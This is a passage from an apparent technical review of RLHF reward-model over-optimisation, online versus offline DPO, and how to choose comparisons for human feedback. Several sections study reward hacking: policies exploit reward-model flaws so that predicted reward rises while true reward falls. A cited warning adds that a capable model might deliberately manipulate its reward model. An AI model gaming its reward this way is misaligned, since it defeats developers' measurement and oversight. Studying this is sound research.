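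The first round failed in the familiar way, with the true reward falling sharply and becoming negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between predicted and true reward had narrowed. The gains shrank with each round and began to level off after the third.

Wolf and colleagues also compared several ways of using the judgements, always restarting the policy from the same supervised model. In one version, they trained each reward model only on the newest round of data. The fourth reward model therefore had about as many comparisons as the first, but from a later policy, and it largely prevented the collapse. This is stronger evidence for fresh judgements than most, because neither the number of labels nor the policy's starting point changed, but it comes from only four runs.

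Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats. A mixed sample from all rounds, the size of a single round, did only slightly better than the newest data alone, so much of pooling's advantage seems to come from having four times as many labels. The reported results do not include a reward model trained on the same number of labels from the starting model, so they do not show how closely a larger offline dataset could have matched the pooled result.

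Frequent feedback did not always correct a policy that had already over-optimised. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had narrowed the range of its responses, so later rounds had little variety to learn from. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies. This version improved steadily on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

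This complicates Gao and colleagues' prediction, because their formula describes a policy that continues from one round to the next, which was the least successful arrangement here. The formula also assumes that α and β stay constant, which seems unlikely once a policy has lost much of its variety. New judgements work best if developers add them before that loss, or restart the policy after it.

Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every version, and average scores did not show all of it. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of predicted and true rewards, the gap between them grew again at high KL divergence in every round, fastest in the first. Each reward model had learned from the previous policy's responses, and during the round the new policy could still start producing responses unlike those.

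### Reward models from another family

Developers can also reuse a frozen reward model for a different policy. They might use a public benchmark to choose one, based on how often each reward model picks the better response from a fixed set. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built such a benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, from 1,865 prompts, with responses from 20 models and some written by people, and used it to evaluate more than 100 reward models.

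A good score on the benchmark predicted good results in best-of-n sampling and was a helpful guide for reinforcement learning. But the highest-scoring reward model was not necessarily the best one to train a policy against. Performance after training could fall significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, that is, if they were built from different underlying models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise choosing a reward model from the same lineage as the policy.

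An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found an even worse mismatch for the original RewardBench. Among the top reward models, those with higher benchmark scores tended to produce policies that performed worse after training.

Both results fit the coverage argument and resemble Ibarz and colleagues' finding that a reward model could work for the agent it had trained with and fail for a new one. But a reward model's lineage is the model it was built from, which is separate from which model's responses people compared. Models of different lineages may also represent text differently, so the drop in performance may not be due to distribution shift alone.

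A reward model can therefore become unsuitable between training runs as well as within one. If developers replace the underlying model but keep the old reward model, the two are mismatched before training begins.

### When freezing does little harm

The tests differ greatly in how much the policy had to learn after the judgements ended:

| Test | Judge | Responses behind the frozen reward model | Effect of freezing |
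|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Program | Untrained policy | Poor performance, endless volleys in Pong |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Program | One agent's whole training run | Much worse in three of nine games |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | People | Pretrained language model | No clear difference |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | People | Pretrained language model | Lost about 65% of comparisons |
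| Gao and colleagues | Reward model | Supervised language model | Improvement, then decline |
| Wolf and colleagues, first round | Reward model | Supervised language model | Collapse beyond about 200 nats |

An easy task is one condition that seems to make freezing the reward model safe. In the style tasks, the policy only had to continue a text by up to 24 tokens in a given tone, and the pretrained model behind the reward model could probably already distinguish happy text from sad. A summary can fail in many more ways, such as by inventing a fact or attaching a true one to the wrong person. On each dataset, only six of 30 summaries from the starting model were accurate, so people had few accurate summaries with which to teach the reward model.

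A reward model trained once can also remain reliable if the policy changes only a little. Gao and colleagues' curves show a real improvement before the decline, so a developer who stops early enough avoids it. The KL divergence at which the decline begins varies with the task, the reward model and the training method, so no single limit is safe everywhere. Stiennon and colleagues' final summarisation policy, at 18 nats, had moved much less than the policies that collapsed in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, but summaries and chat responses are too different to compare the two figures directly. Harmless changes in wording also increase KL divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can exploit a flaw in the reward model and barely increase it.

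When Gao and colleagues replaced a policy of 1.2 billion parameters with one of six billion, the larger policy started with better responses and gained less from training. But its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between predicted and true reward was about the same, so the frozen reward model was no safer with the stronger policy. Stopping early sacrifices less with a strong model only because it has less to gain from further training. They tried only two policy sizes, both much weaker than current systems, and they warn that a sufficiently capable model might deliberately manipulate its reward model, so their curves might not apply to it.

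Stopping early also requires recognising the peak. In Ibarz and colleagues' failed runs and Gao and colleagues' curves, the predicted reward kept rising while the true reward fell. Researchers could see the decline only because they had the game score or the gold model. Without these, people have to compare responses from successive versions of the policy. With about 400 comparisons, the estimate of how often people prefer the newer version would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not the gentle decline just after the peak. Ziegler and colleagues used far more judgements to train a reward model for summaries, so having people check the current policy is practical even for a developer who never updates the reward model.

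## Does the gain come from new judgements or only from new responses?

Online and offline training can differ in two ways at once. The policy may learn from its own current responses instead of stored ones, and the judge may gain new information about what people want. Only the second requires more work from people, yet many of the experiments used to argue for "online" training generate new responses without collecting new human judgements.

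Tang and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2024. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues asked why new responses should help at all if the judge has learned nothing new (*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, 2025). Zhang, Zhou and Cai tried to get the same benefit from old responses (*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, 2026). Guo, Zhang and colleagues collected new judgements as well as new responses, but the judgements came from a language model (*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, 2024).

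| Responses the policy learns from | Fixed judge, no new judgements | New judgements during training |
|---|---|---|
| Old | DPO on stored comparisons; preference distillation by Zhang and colleagues | PEBBLE, in the tests by Hu and colleagues |
| Current | Online runs by Tang and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues; Ziegler and colleagues' offline labels | Ziegler and colleagues' online labels; Bai and colleagues' weekly policies; Wolf and colleagues; Guo and colleagues |

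Comparing the cells down the left column shows the effect of new responses, and comparing those across the bottom row, from left to right, shows the effect of new judgements. The language model that Guo and colleagues used as a judge doesn't change during training, but it belongs on the right because it judges each new pair directly, as a person would, whereas a frozen reward model has to extrapolate from old judgements.

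### New responses with the same judgements

Tang and colleagues used four public datasets of comparisons, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They relabelled every pair with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. The online method used the same labels to train a smaller preference model, which then chose the better response in each pair the policy generated during training.

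Both methods used IPO, a loss related to DPO. IPO pushes the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, measured relative to the starting model, towards a fixed target. The methods therefore differed only in where the responses came from and which model labelled them.

A policy can score better simply because training has moved it further from the starting model, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from that model. At the same divergence, the online policies generally won more often against a fixed baseline, as judged by the 11-billion-parameter model. Their peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets, although the advantage was smaller for chat and harmlessness. If anything, the comparison favoured offline training, because the researchers tried many settings for it and only one for online training.

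One of several explanations they tested was that a changing policy might produce a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test this, they saved all the pairs from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. In the original order, these pairs would reproduce the online run exactly. In random order, they were hardly better than the original dataset, except on chat, where they came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so the responses can come from a slightly earlier version of the policy.

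Better responses did not close the gap either. When both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, which wrote very good responses, offline training improved only slightly on the starting model. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, and so resembled what the policy would write at the beginning of training.

Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with a loss that simply raises the probability of the winning response. Online training still did better than offline training except on chat, but training on the shuffled pairs did about as well as the online run. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters, but the shuffled pairs also worked better with larger policies on two of three tasks. A wider range of responses may therefore explain more of the gain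 for large policies than the main experiment suggests.

### Ranking responses and writing them

The most surprising result concerned the policies' ability to rank responses. A policy trained in this way can double as a judge. It predicts that response A will beat response B if

log( π(A|x) / ρ(A|x) ) > log( π(B|x) / ρ(B|x) )

that is, if training has raised the probability of A by a larger factor than that of B. The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly. The online policies mostly ranked fewer than half correctly, yet they wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had almost no correlation with the quality of what the policy wrote.

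The loss helps explain this, because it depends only on the gap between two responses. Suppose a policy gives the winner and the loser a probability of 1% each, and training lowers them to 0.5% and 0.1%. The policy now ranks the pair correctly, but it has moved 1.4 percentage points of probability to responses that nobody compared. Tang and colleagues found that the stored winners became less probable in every kind of run, especially offline. If the policy writes the next pairs itself, any response that has become common will soon be judged.

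A frozen reward model can still misjudge fresh responses. The smaller preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the stored responses.

### Why new responses should not help in theory

Swamy and colleagues argue that this gain is puzzling, because a reward model knows only what it learned from the stored comparisons and the pretrained model beneath it. Offline training can use both of these too. Their argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data cannot add information about its source. If people's preferences produce a dataset D, and D is the only source of a reward model r, then

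I(preferences; r) ≤ I(preferences; D)

where I is mutual information. Labelling a million new responses with r adds nothing to the right-hand side.

New human judgements can add information that is not in D, because they are not derived from it. If a reward model overrates flattery, it will repeat the mistake on a thousand new flattering answers, whereas a person might expose it in the first few. A judge model that is larger or trained differently can also add knowledge from outside D, so the argument applies in full only when the reward model and the policy share the same starting point and data.

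The inequality limits the available information, but one method might still use it better than the other. Swamy and colleagues therefore also prove that the two methods find the same policies under ideal conditions. They start from the fact that any policy π can serve as a reward model by scoring each response y to a prompt x with log π(y|x). Offline training picks the policy π̂ whose scores best fit the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model.

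The two-stage method instead picks the best reward model r, then finds the policy that maximises the average reward plus an entropy bonus for variety. This policy gives each response y a probability proportional to exp r(y). If the available reward models are exactly the scores that policies can express, the best one is r = log π̂, where π̂ is the policy that offline training finds directly. Reinforcement learning then also returns π̂, because exp(log π̂) = π̂.

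The same cancellation occurs with a KL penalty. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, the starting model writes each half of the time, and the penalty's weight, β, is 1. The reward model learns to score A one point higher than B, and the best policy for that reward writes A 73% of the time. DPO fits the same 73% without a reward model.

This equivalence requires that the reward models and policies can express the same set of scores, that training finds the exact optimum at each stage, and that both methods model comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. With a KL penalty, the available policies must also include those that would fit the comparisons best if any policy were allowed. The theorem does not require a large dataset or good coverage, because it shows only that the two methods reach the same result, which may be a bad one.

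*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy too simple to fit people's preferences. Even with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, DPO can move the policy in the right direction, in the wrong one or not at all, depending on how often people compare each pair. Covering every response therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy.

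### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Despite the theorem, Swamy and colleagues found a gap when they tried to match its conditions. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, starting the reward model and the policy from the same supervised model and giving them the same human comparisons. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones, over three runs:

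| Training | 1.4-billion-parameter policy | 2.8-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the supervised model took as many training steps as one pass of offline DPO, so extra training does not explain why online DPO did better. No one provided new judgements in either case.

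Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good judge is simpler than a good writer. Checking whether a summary is faithful to a post, for example, may be easier than writing a faithful one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a modest number of comparisons may be enough to fit the judge. Reinforcement learning then returns only policies that are best according to some simple judge, while offline training has to search through all policies. The benefit comes from narrowing the search, which requires no new information.

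A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of up to 25 summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries does not require as large a network as writing them.

If the explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. One test made writing much easier by limiting summaries to two words. With this limit, an extra round of online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. Another test made judging harder by rewarding overlap with a human-written summary hidden from the model. Judging perfectly would require that summary, and a model that had it could output it as its answer. The extra round changed the score in this test from 0.354 to 0.352.

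Both predictions held, but there could be other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so the stored pairs may cover much more of what the policy writes. In the overlap test, a reward model without access to the human summaries may have been too inaccurate to help. Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as the one they failed to refute, which seems fair.

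They had more success ruling out a computational explanation. Redundant data can make a problem easier to solve, much as filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier even if the puzzle already has only one solution. But when they added new prompts and nearly tripled the data for online DPO, the smaller policy's win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6%.

### Using the reward model without new responses

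If the benefit comes from having a separate judge, offline training might get it by learning from that judge's judgements of the old responses. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2026 and also found evidence that a condition of the equivalence theorem fails in practice. When they flipped preference labels at random, a policy acting as its own judge could memorise them all, but a separate reward model built on the same network could not. The reward model is less able to fit noise because its final layer outputs a single score, while a policy's outputs a value for every token in its vocabulary.

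Their method, DP3O, first fits a reward model to the stored comparisons. It then trains the policy on the same pairs but replaces each all-or-nothing label with a softer target,

target = α + (1 − α) p

where p is the reward model's probability that the recorded winner is better, and α sets the weight on the original label. With ordinary DPO, the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap between the responses widens, even if the choice was close. If α is 0 and p is 73%, the loss is lowest when the policy also predicts 73%, so a doubtful comparison has less influence.

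A controlled test with a simulated judge compared DP3O with DPO and iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, a fixed reward model labels new responses over three rounds. Win rates are averages over two sets of reference responses, and the last two columns give results after some training labels were randomly flipped.

| Method | Responses | No flipped labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
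| DPO | Old | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | Old | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | New in each round | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, DP3O closed about half of the gap in win rate between DPO and iterative DPO, and about a third of the gap in true reward. Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of iterative DPO, which is generous. It did train faster, taking 1.55 hours compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO. The results suggest that much of the benefit comes from having a separate reward model, and some from new responses. However, the simulated judge followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which makes its preferences easier for a reward model of the same form to learn.

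The results with noisy labels show how much the value of new responses depends on the judge. With 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO got worse each round, falling from 19.3% to 12.8% and then 11.3%. The policy kept training on its reward model's mistakes, with no new judgements to correct them.

### Policies that learn more from old responses

Even a consistent judge does not guarantee that a policy will learn more from its own responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, used one preference model to label both stored responses and new ones from the policy. They trained three language models with DPO and measured their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of responses to instructions, with a correction for length:

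| Policy | Before training | After stored responses | After its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr, after one round on stored responses | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3 gained about three times as much from its own responses as from stored ones, while Zephyr initially gained less than half as much. After a round of training on stored responses, Zephyr also gained more from its own. Sun and colleagues suggest that a policy first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality ones to refine its behaviour. They inferred the two stages from results like these, and Phi-2's changes are small. Still, the pattern fits Kim and colleagues' theory that fresh pairs work best once the policy produces some good responses.

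*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar reversal. A Mistral base model learned more from responses by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, than from its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already learned to follow instructions, learned more from their own responses.

The benefit of new responses may also depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) presents evidence that a policy's own responses help mainly when answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. It recommends combining old and new responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes one way to do this. Developers generate a batch of the policy's responses before training and mix them with an existing dataset, so they don't need to keep a judge available throughout the run.

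*CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, provides evidence on the other side. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings with its own responses, but gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, with responses from aya-3B. *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. However, aya-3B is a smaller model, so quality may still have played a part.

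### When the judgements are new as well

Guo and colleagues changed both the responses and the judge. At each step, the policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, wrote two responses, and a large version of PaLM 2 picked the better one. DPO then updated the policy on that pair. Their offline version of DPO used stored human comparisons. Human raters compared the two finished policies and scored their responses from 1 to 5:

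| Task | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Online score | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

These are large differences. The online policy wrote longer responses, which raters often prefer, but its summaries also scored higher than others of similar length. However, human raters were involved only in the evaluation, so the results do not show the effect of fresh human feedback during training.

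The size of the judge accounts for much of the gain. When a PaLM 2 model no larger than the policy made the judgements, the online policy's summaries scored 3.41, slightly below the 3.46 for offline DPO with human labels. New responses and new judgements therefore did not beat old human judgements without a stronger judge.

Guo and colleagues came closer to isolating the value of new judgements by training another online policy with a fixed reward model, which had learned from the large PaLM 2 model's earlier labels. Both policies learned from their own current responses, but the one with the fixed reward model won less than 30% of comparisons against the one that the large PaLM 2 model judged directly. Another language model, Gemini Pro, decided the winners.

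Guo and colleagues attribute this to the policy drifting away from the responses the reward model was trained on. That is plausible, but the reward model also only approximates the large model that labelled its training data, so it could do worse even on familiar responses. Periodically retraining it on new labels from the large model would help separate the two causes. Guo and colleagues considered such retraining feasible but too costly and complicated.

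An experiment in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* found a gain from new responses without new judgements from GPT-4o. GPT-4o first labelled pairs of summaries from the supervised model, and the researchers trained both a DPO policy and a reward model on those labels. The DPO policy had a win rate of 56.8%. When the reward model relabelled summaries from the same supervised model, DPO on its labels reached 58.8%, so for these summaries the reward model's labels were as useful as GPT-4o's. The reward model then labelled new summaries from the DPO policy, and another round of training raised the win rate to 65.2%. GPT-4o did not label these new summaries for comparison, so the experiment does not show how much its judgements would have added.

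Among the experiments with human labels, Ziegler and colleagues' comes closest to varying only when the judgements were collected, because the policy trained on its own current responses in both cases. Fresh judgements had an uncertain advantage on summaries and none on the style tasks.

The gains that Tang et al., Swamy et al. and Zhang et al. measured do not add to that evidence, because a frozen reward model can produce them without new human labels. To measure the value of new labels, developers should therefore use as a baseline a policy that learns from its own new responses with a frozen reward model. Comparing fresh human feedback with DPO on stored pairs would credit the feedback with improvements that the reward model could have produced alone.

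People could hardly judge every new response. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 training steps, or 256,000 pairs of responses, to visibly change their policy's behaviour. Judging every pair would take more than four times as many judgements as Ziegler and colleagues collected for a summarisation run. Developers who want new human judgements therefore have to choose which few responses to show people.

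## Is the most recent behaviour the most informative thing to ask about?

The simplest way to choose responses for people to compare is to draw two at random from the current policy. Other proposed methods select pairs on which reward models disagree, push the policy towards responses it rarely produces, or pair the current policy's responses with another policy's. To compare these methods, it helps to know how much information one human judgement can provide.

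### The information in one comparison

Suppose a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as accuracy and friendliness, and the reward model has to learn the weights. Let g be the difference between two responses on one feature, and p the probability that a person prefers the first response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one comparison gives

p(1 − p) × g²

of Fisher information about that feature's weight. Fisher information is the standard measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. With enough comparisons, the variance of the best estimate is about one divided by the total information, so quadrupling the information halves the typical error. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, extend the formula to reward models in general, with g as the difference between the gradients of the two scores.

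The factor p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the answer is. It equals 0.25 when people are equally likely to choose either response. When the rewards differ by four points, people choose the better response 98% of the time, and p(1 − p) falls to about 0.018, a fourteenth of its value at even odds. The factor g² measures how much the responses differ. If they are nearly identical, the answer is very unpredictable, but we learn almost nothing from it about what people value.

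Feng and colleagues therefore recommend pairs of similar quality with very different gradients, but these two aims can conflict. If the responses differ in only one feature, and its weight is one, the difference in the feature is also the difference in reward:

| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.249 | 0.002 |
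| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.021 |

The most informative pair here has a gap of about 2.4, and people judge it correctly eleven times out of twelve. A pair that splits people evenly is informative only if the responses differ in several ways that cancel out, as when an accurate but curt answer is paired with a friendly but vague one. People's choices between those two show how much accuracy they would give up for friendliness.

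Random pairs of responses from the current policy can easily be uninformative, as in the earlier flattery example, and more of them are uninformative as training narrows the policy's range. If 90% of its responses to a prompt are of one type, 81% of the pairs will compare that type with itself. People also never get to judge good responses that the policy doesn't produce.

More information about the reward function does not always improve the policy, and Feng and colleagues work out which information matters. Let δ be the error in the reward model's parameters. Near the best policy, this error lowers the KL-penalised objective by about

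δᵀΣδ / 2β

where Σ is the covariance of the reward's gradient over the best policy's responses. Errors are therefore costly when they affect how the reward model ranks the responses that the best policy writes. This supports asking about recent behaviour as long as each policy is closer to the best one than its predecessors were, which would also explain why Hu and colleagues' simulated robots did worse when judges saw older clips. Early in training, though, the current policy may be a long way from the best one.

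### Asking where reward models disagree

Nobody knows p before asking, and the formula leaves out what the reward model has learned from earlier comparisons. Disagreement-based selection deals with both problems by showing people the pairs on which several reward models differ most. The models tend to agree on pairs where earlier judgements make the answer clear, and to differ on the rest.

Suppose five reward models each predict a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first response in one pair, but predict 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90% for another pair. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so the person's answer has a total variance of 0.25 in each case. For the first pair, all of this variance is randomness in people's choices, which the models already predict. For the second, 0.128 of the 0.25 comes from disagreement between the models, so the answer will be evidence against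 some of them. A rule that selects pairs only by how close the average prediction is to 50% would rate the two pairs equally.

Asghari and colleagues apply this rule to a language model. Instead of training 100 separate reward models, they attach 100 small scoring heads to one shared network, which adds less than 5% to its nine billion parameters. Each head combines a fixed random function with one that training adjusts, so the heads continue to differ where there is little data. In one example, the task was to classify the sentiment of a passage about water intake as positive or negative. The heads disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer, and most about "positive" and "Neutral", which give a judge a real choice.

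Choosing queries by disagreement can mean asking the judge about behaviour that the policy has abandoned, as the robot experiments suggested. Asghari and colleagues avoid this by drawing every candidate from the current policy. Their rule still misses errors that all the heads share, and it cannot select a good response that the policy never writes.

### Pushing the policy towards untried responses

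Most online methods rely on the policy's own randomness to produce new responses. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail badly. In their example, the policy chooses between two responses, and the starting model hardly ever writes the better one. If the weight β on the KL penalty is below about 0.087, online DPO has a constant chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective for as many as

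½ exp(1 / 8β)

comparisons. That is only about 32 comparisons at β = 0.03, but about 134,000 at β = 0.01. Offline and batched DPO can fail in the same way, because the better response may never appear for anyone to judge.

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) changes online DPO in two ways. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the starting model writes the other. After people compare them, the next policy is the one that minimises

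DPO loss on all comparisons + α Σ log π(y′)

where the sum runs over all the responses y′ that the starting model has written so far, and α sets the strength of exploration. The second term favours policies that make those responses less probable and therefore move probability to others. If the comparisons have already shown the others to be bad, the DPO loss can outweigh this bonus. XPO is a form of optimism, an established principle in reinforcement learning by which a learner treats uncertain options as if they were good. If an option is good, the learner gains reward, and if it is bad, the learner finds that out.

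Xie and colleagues prove that after T comparisons, XPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

(V + R) exp(2R) × √(C log N / T)

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. R is the range of the true rewards, V limits the rewards that the candidate policies imply, and N is the number of candidates. C is the coverability coefficient, which, as in Weng and colleagues' online bounds, does not depend on any existing dataset. The guarantee can therefore be useful even if the starting model almost never writes the best response.

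The proof depends on how XPO chooses its pairs, and the newest pairs are not the best ones for it to ask about. Xie and colleagues warn that if both responses come from the current policy, XPO may explore too little when β is small, even if the starting model has good coverage. The second response can instead come from the starting model, another fixed source or a mixture of all the policies so far.

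The experimental support is weaker than the theory. In a test with three batched rounds and a preference model as judge, XPO scored 29.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3% for ordinary iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, XPO scored 27.2 and iterative DPO scored 24.9. XPO also did better on school mathematics, by 76.0% to 72.9%. But Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can shift the chat results by three or four points, which is more than XPO gained on either chat benchmark.

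### The cost of a weak opponent

XPO's guarantee includes a factor of exp(2R), and the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of T, so the number of comparisons needed grows with exp(4R). Widening the range of rewards from one point to four therefore multiplies that number by more than 160,000.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this factor to comparisons between responses with very different rewards. Suppose the starting model's response has a reward of 0 and two new responses have rewards of 6 and 8. People prefer the first new response to the starting model's 99.75% of the time, and the second 99.97% of the time. A developer would need about 2,500 comparisons for each new response to tell those two rates apart. Comparing the new responses directly would take only a handful of comparisons, because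 people prefer the second to the first 88% of the time.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent as training goes on. In the first stage, the policy's responses compete with the starting model's. The policy that results becomes the opponent for the next stage, and so on. The exploration bonus favours policies that might beat the present opponent more often, instead of policies that might earn more reward. A stage with a weak opponent can still produce a policy that is better by a fixed amount, so about R stages are enough. The number of comparisons needed is at most proportional to

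d R⁷ log N / ε²

where d is the number of features, N is the number of candidate reward functions and ε is the shortfall the developer will accept. R⁷ is hardly small, but at R = 10 it is ten million, whereas exp(4R) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The main proof assumes that preference probabilities are linear in the features.

Chen and colleagues tested their diagnosis with ordinary iterative DPO. After three rounds, the policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when both responses in each training pair came from the latest policy, and 89.4% when one came from the starting model. In the latter case, the rewards barely changed between the second and third rounds. The win rates differ by less than two points, but the stalled rewards are what we would expect if the policy had stopped learning from easy comparisons.

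Exploration bonuses made little difference. When the reward model used in training judged responses to new prompts like those in training, iterative DPO had a win rate of 72.4%, XPO 73.0% and SE-POPO 73.3%. The spread was wider on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge, where they scored 36.1%, 38.2% and 40.1%. However, Chen and colleagues themselves argue that testing with the training judge is more realistic. Models trained with XPO and SE-POPO also wrote slightly longer responses, which the methods' exploration terms encourage.

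### Mixing the current policy with the starting model

PILAF also changes the source of the two responses, but stays much closer to the current policy. Half of the time, the current policy writes both. Otherwise, one response comes from a policy that exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other from a policy that partly undoes it. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit and written h here. The exaggerated and softened policies use the logits

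(1 + β) h_current − β h_start

(1 − β) h_current + β h_start

The experiments set β to 0.1, which makes the adjustments small. If there are two possible tokens and the probability of one has risen from 50% at the start to 60% now, the exaggerated policy gives that token about 61% and the softened policy gives it about 59%. These differences add up over a long response.

The mixture compensates for the low information in one-sided comparisons. If d is the gap between the two responses' predicted rewards, then

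1 / (p(1 − p)) = 2 + exp(d) + exp(−d)

In the exact version of the method, pairs from the current policy supply the constant in this expression, and pairs from the other two policies supply the exponentials. Each pair then appears in proportion to its probability under the current policy divided by p(1 − p). Relative to evenly matched pairs, people see pairs with a four-point gap about 14 times as often as they would under plain sampling. Dividing by p(1 − p) cancels the same factor in the Fisher information, so near the best policy the reward model becomes most accurate about the differences that matter most to the objective.

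Feng and colleagues prove that with such pairs, the gradient of the DPO loss points in the direction that raises the true objective fastest, apart from a second-order error. They also prove that the final policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to the number of parameters divided by the number of comparisons. This second result holds only in the limit of very many comparisons, so it gives little assurance about a model with eight billion parameters.

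The PILAF experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, and a reward model of similar size served as the judge. The batched test covers only the second round because PILAF is the same as plain sampling before any training. The objective in the table is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence, and higher values are better.

| Source of pairs | Batched: reward | KL | Objective | Online: reward | KL | Objective |
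|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight from current policy | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| Current policy and starting model, with XPO's loss | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

In the batched test, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training, and Feng and colleagues report that it reduced labels and computation by over 40%. Generating a pair with PILAF takes three passes through a model, compared with two for plain sampling, but it requires no extra judgements. In the online test, plain sampling earned almost the same reward, and PILAF's advantage was mostly that its model stayed closer to the starting model.

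XPO's pairs did worst in the online test, although they came second in the batched one. The online result fits Chen and colleagues' argument that a strong policy learns little from comparison with a weak one. But the XPO arm also uses a different loss, so the pairs may not be the cause. PILAF's success is better evidence for adjusting recent responses than for replacing them, since its pairs are close to what the current policy would write.

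### When sampling from the current policy is enough

Two papers from 2025 and 2026 prove that a learner can sometimes do without deliberate exploration. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that fits a model of people's preferences, finds the best policy under that model and samples from it, with no bonus for uncertainty. The proof relies on the KL penalty, which limits how far the best policy can move from the starting model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of exp(1/β), so the learner never rules out a response that the starting model can write. Ordinary reinforcement learning lacks this protection because, without the penalty, the best policy may always choose the same action.

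Wu and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total of the policy's shortfalls over T rounds of comparison. They prove that the regret is at most proportional to

exp(1/β) × D × log(NT)

where D measures how often new pairs can surprise the learner and N is the number of candidate preference models. Earlier work on such general preference models implied a bound that grows with √T. After a million comparisons, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14.

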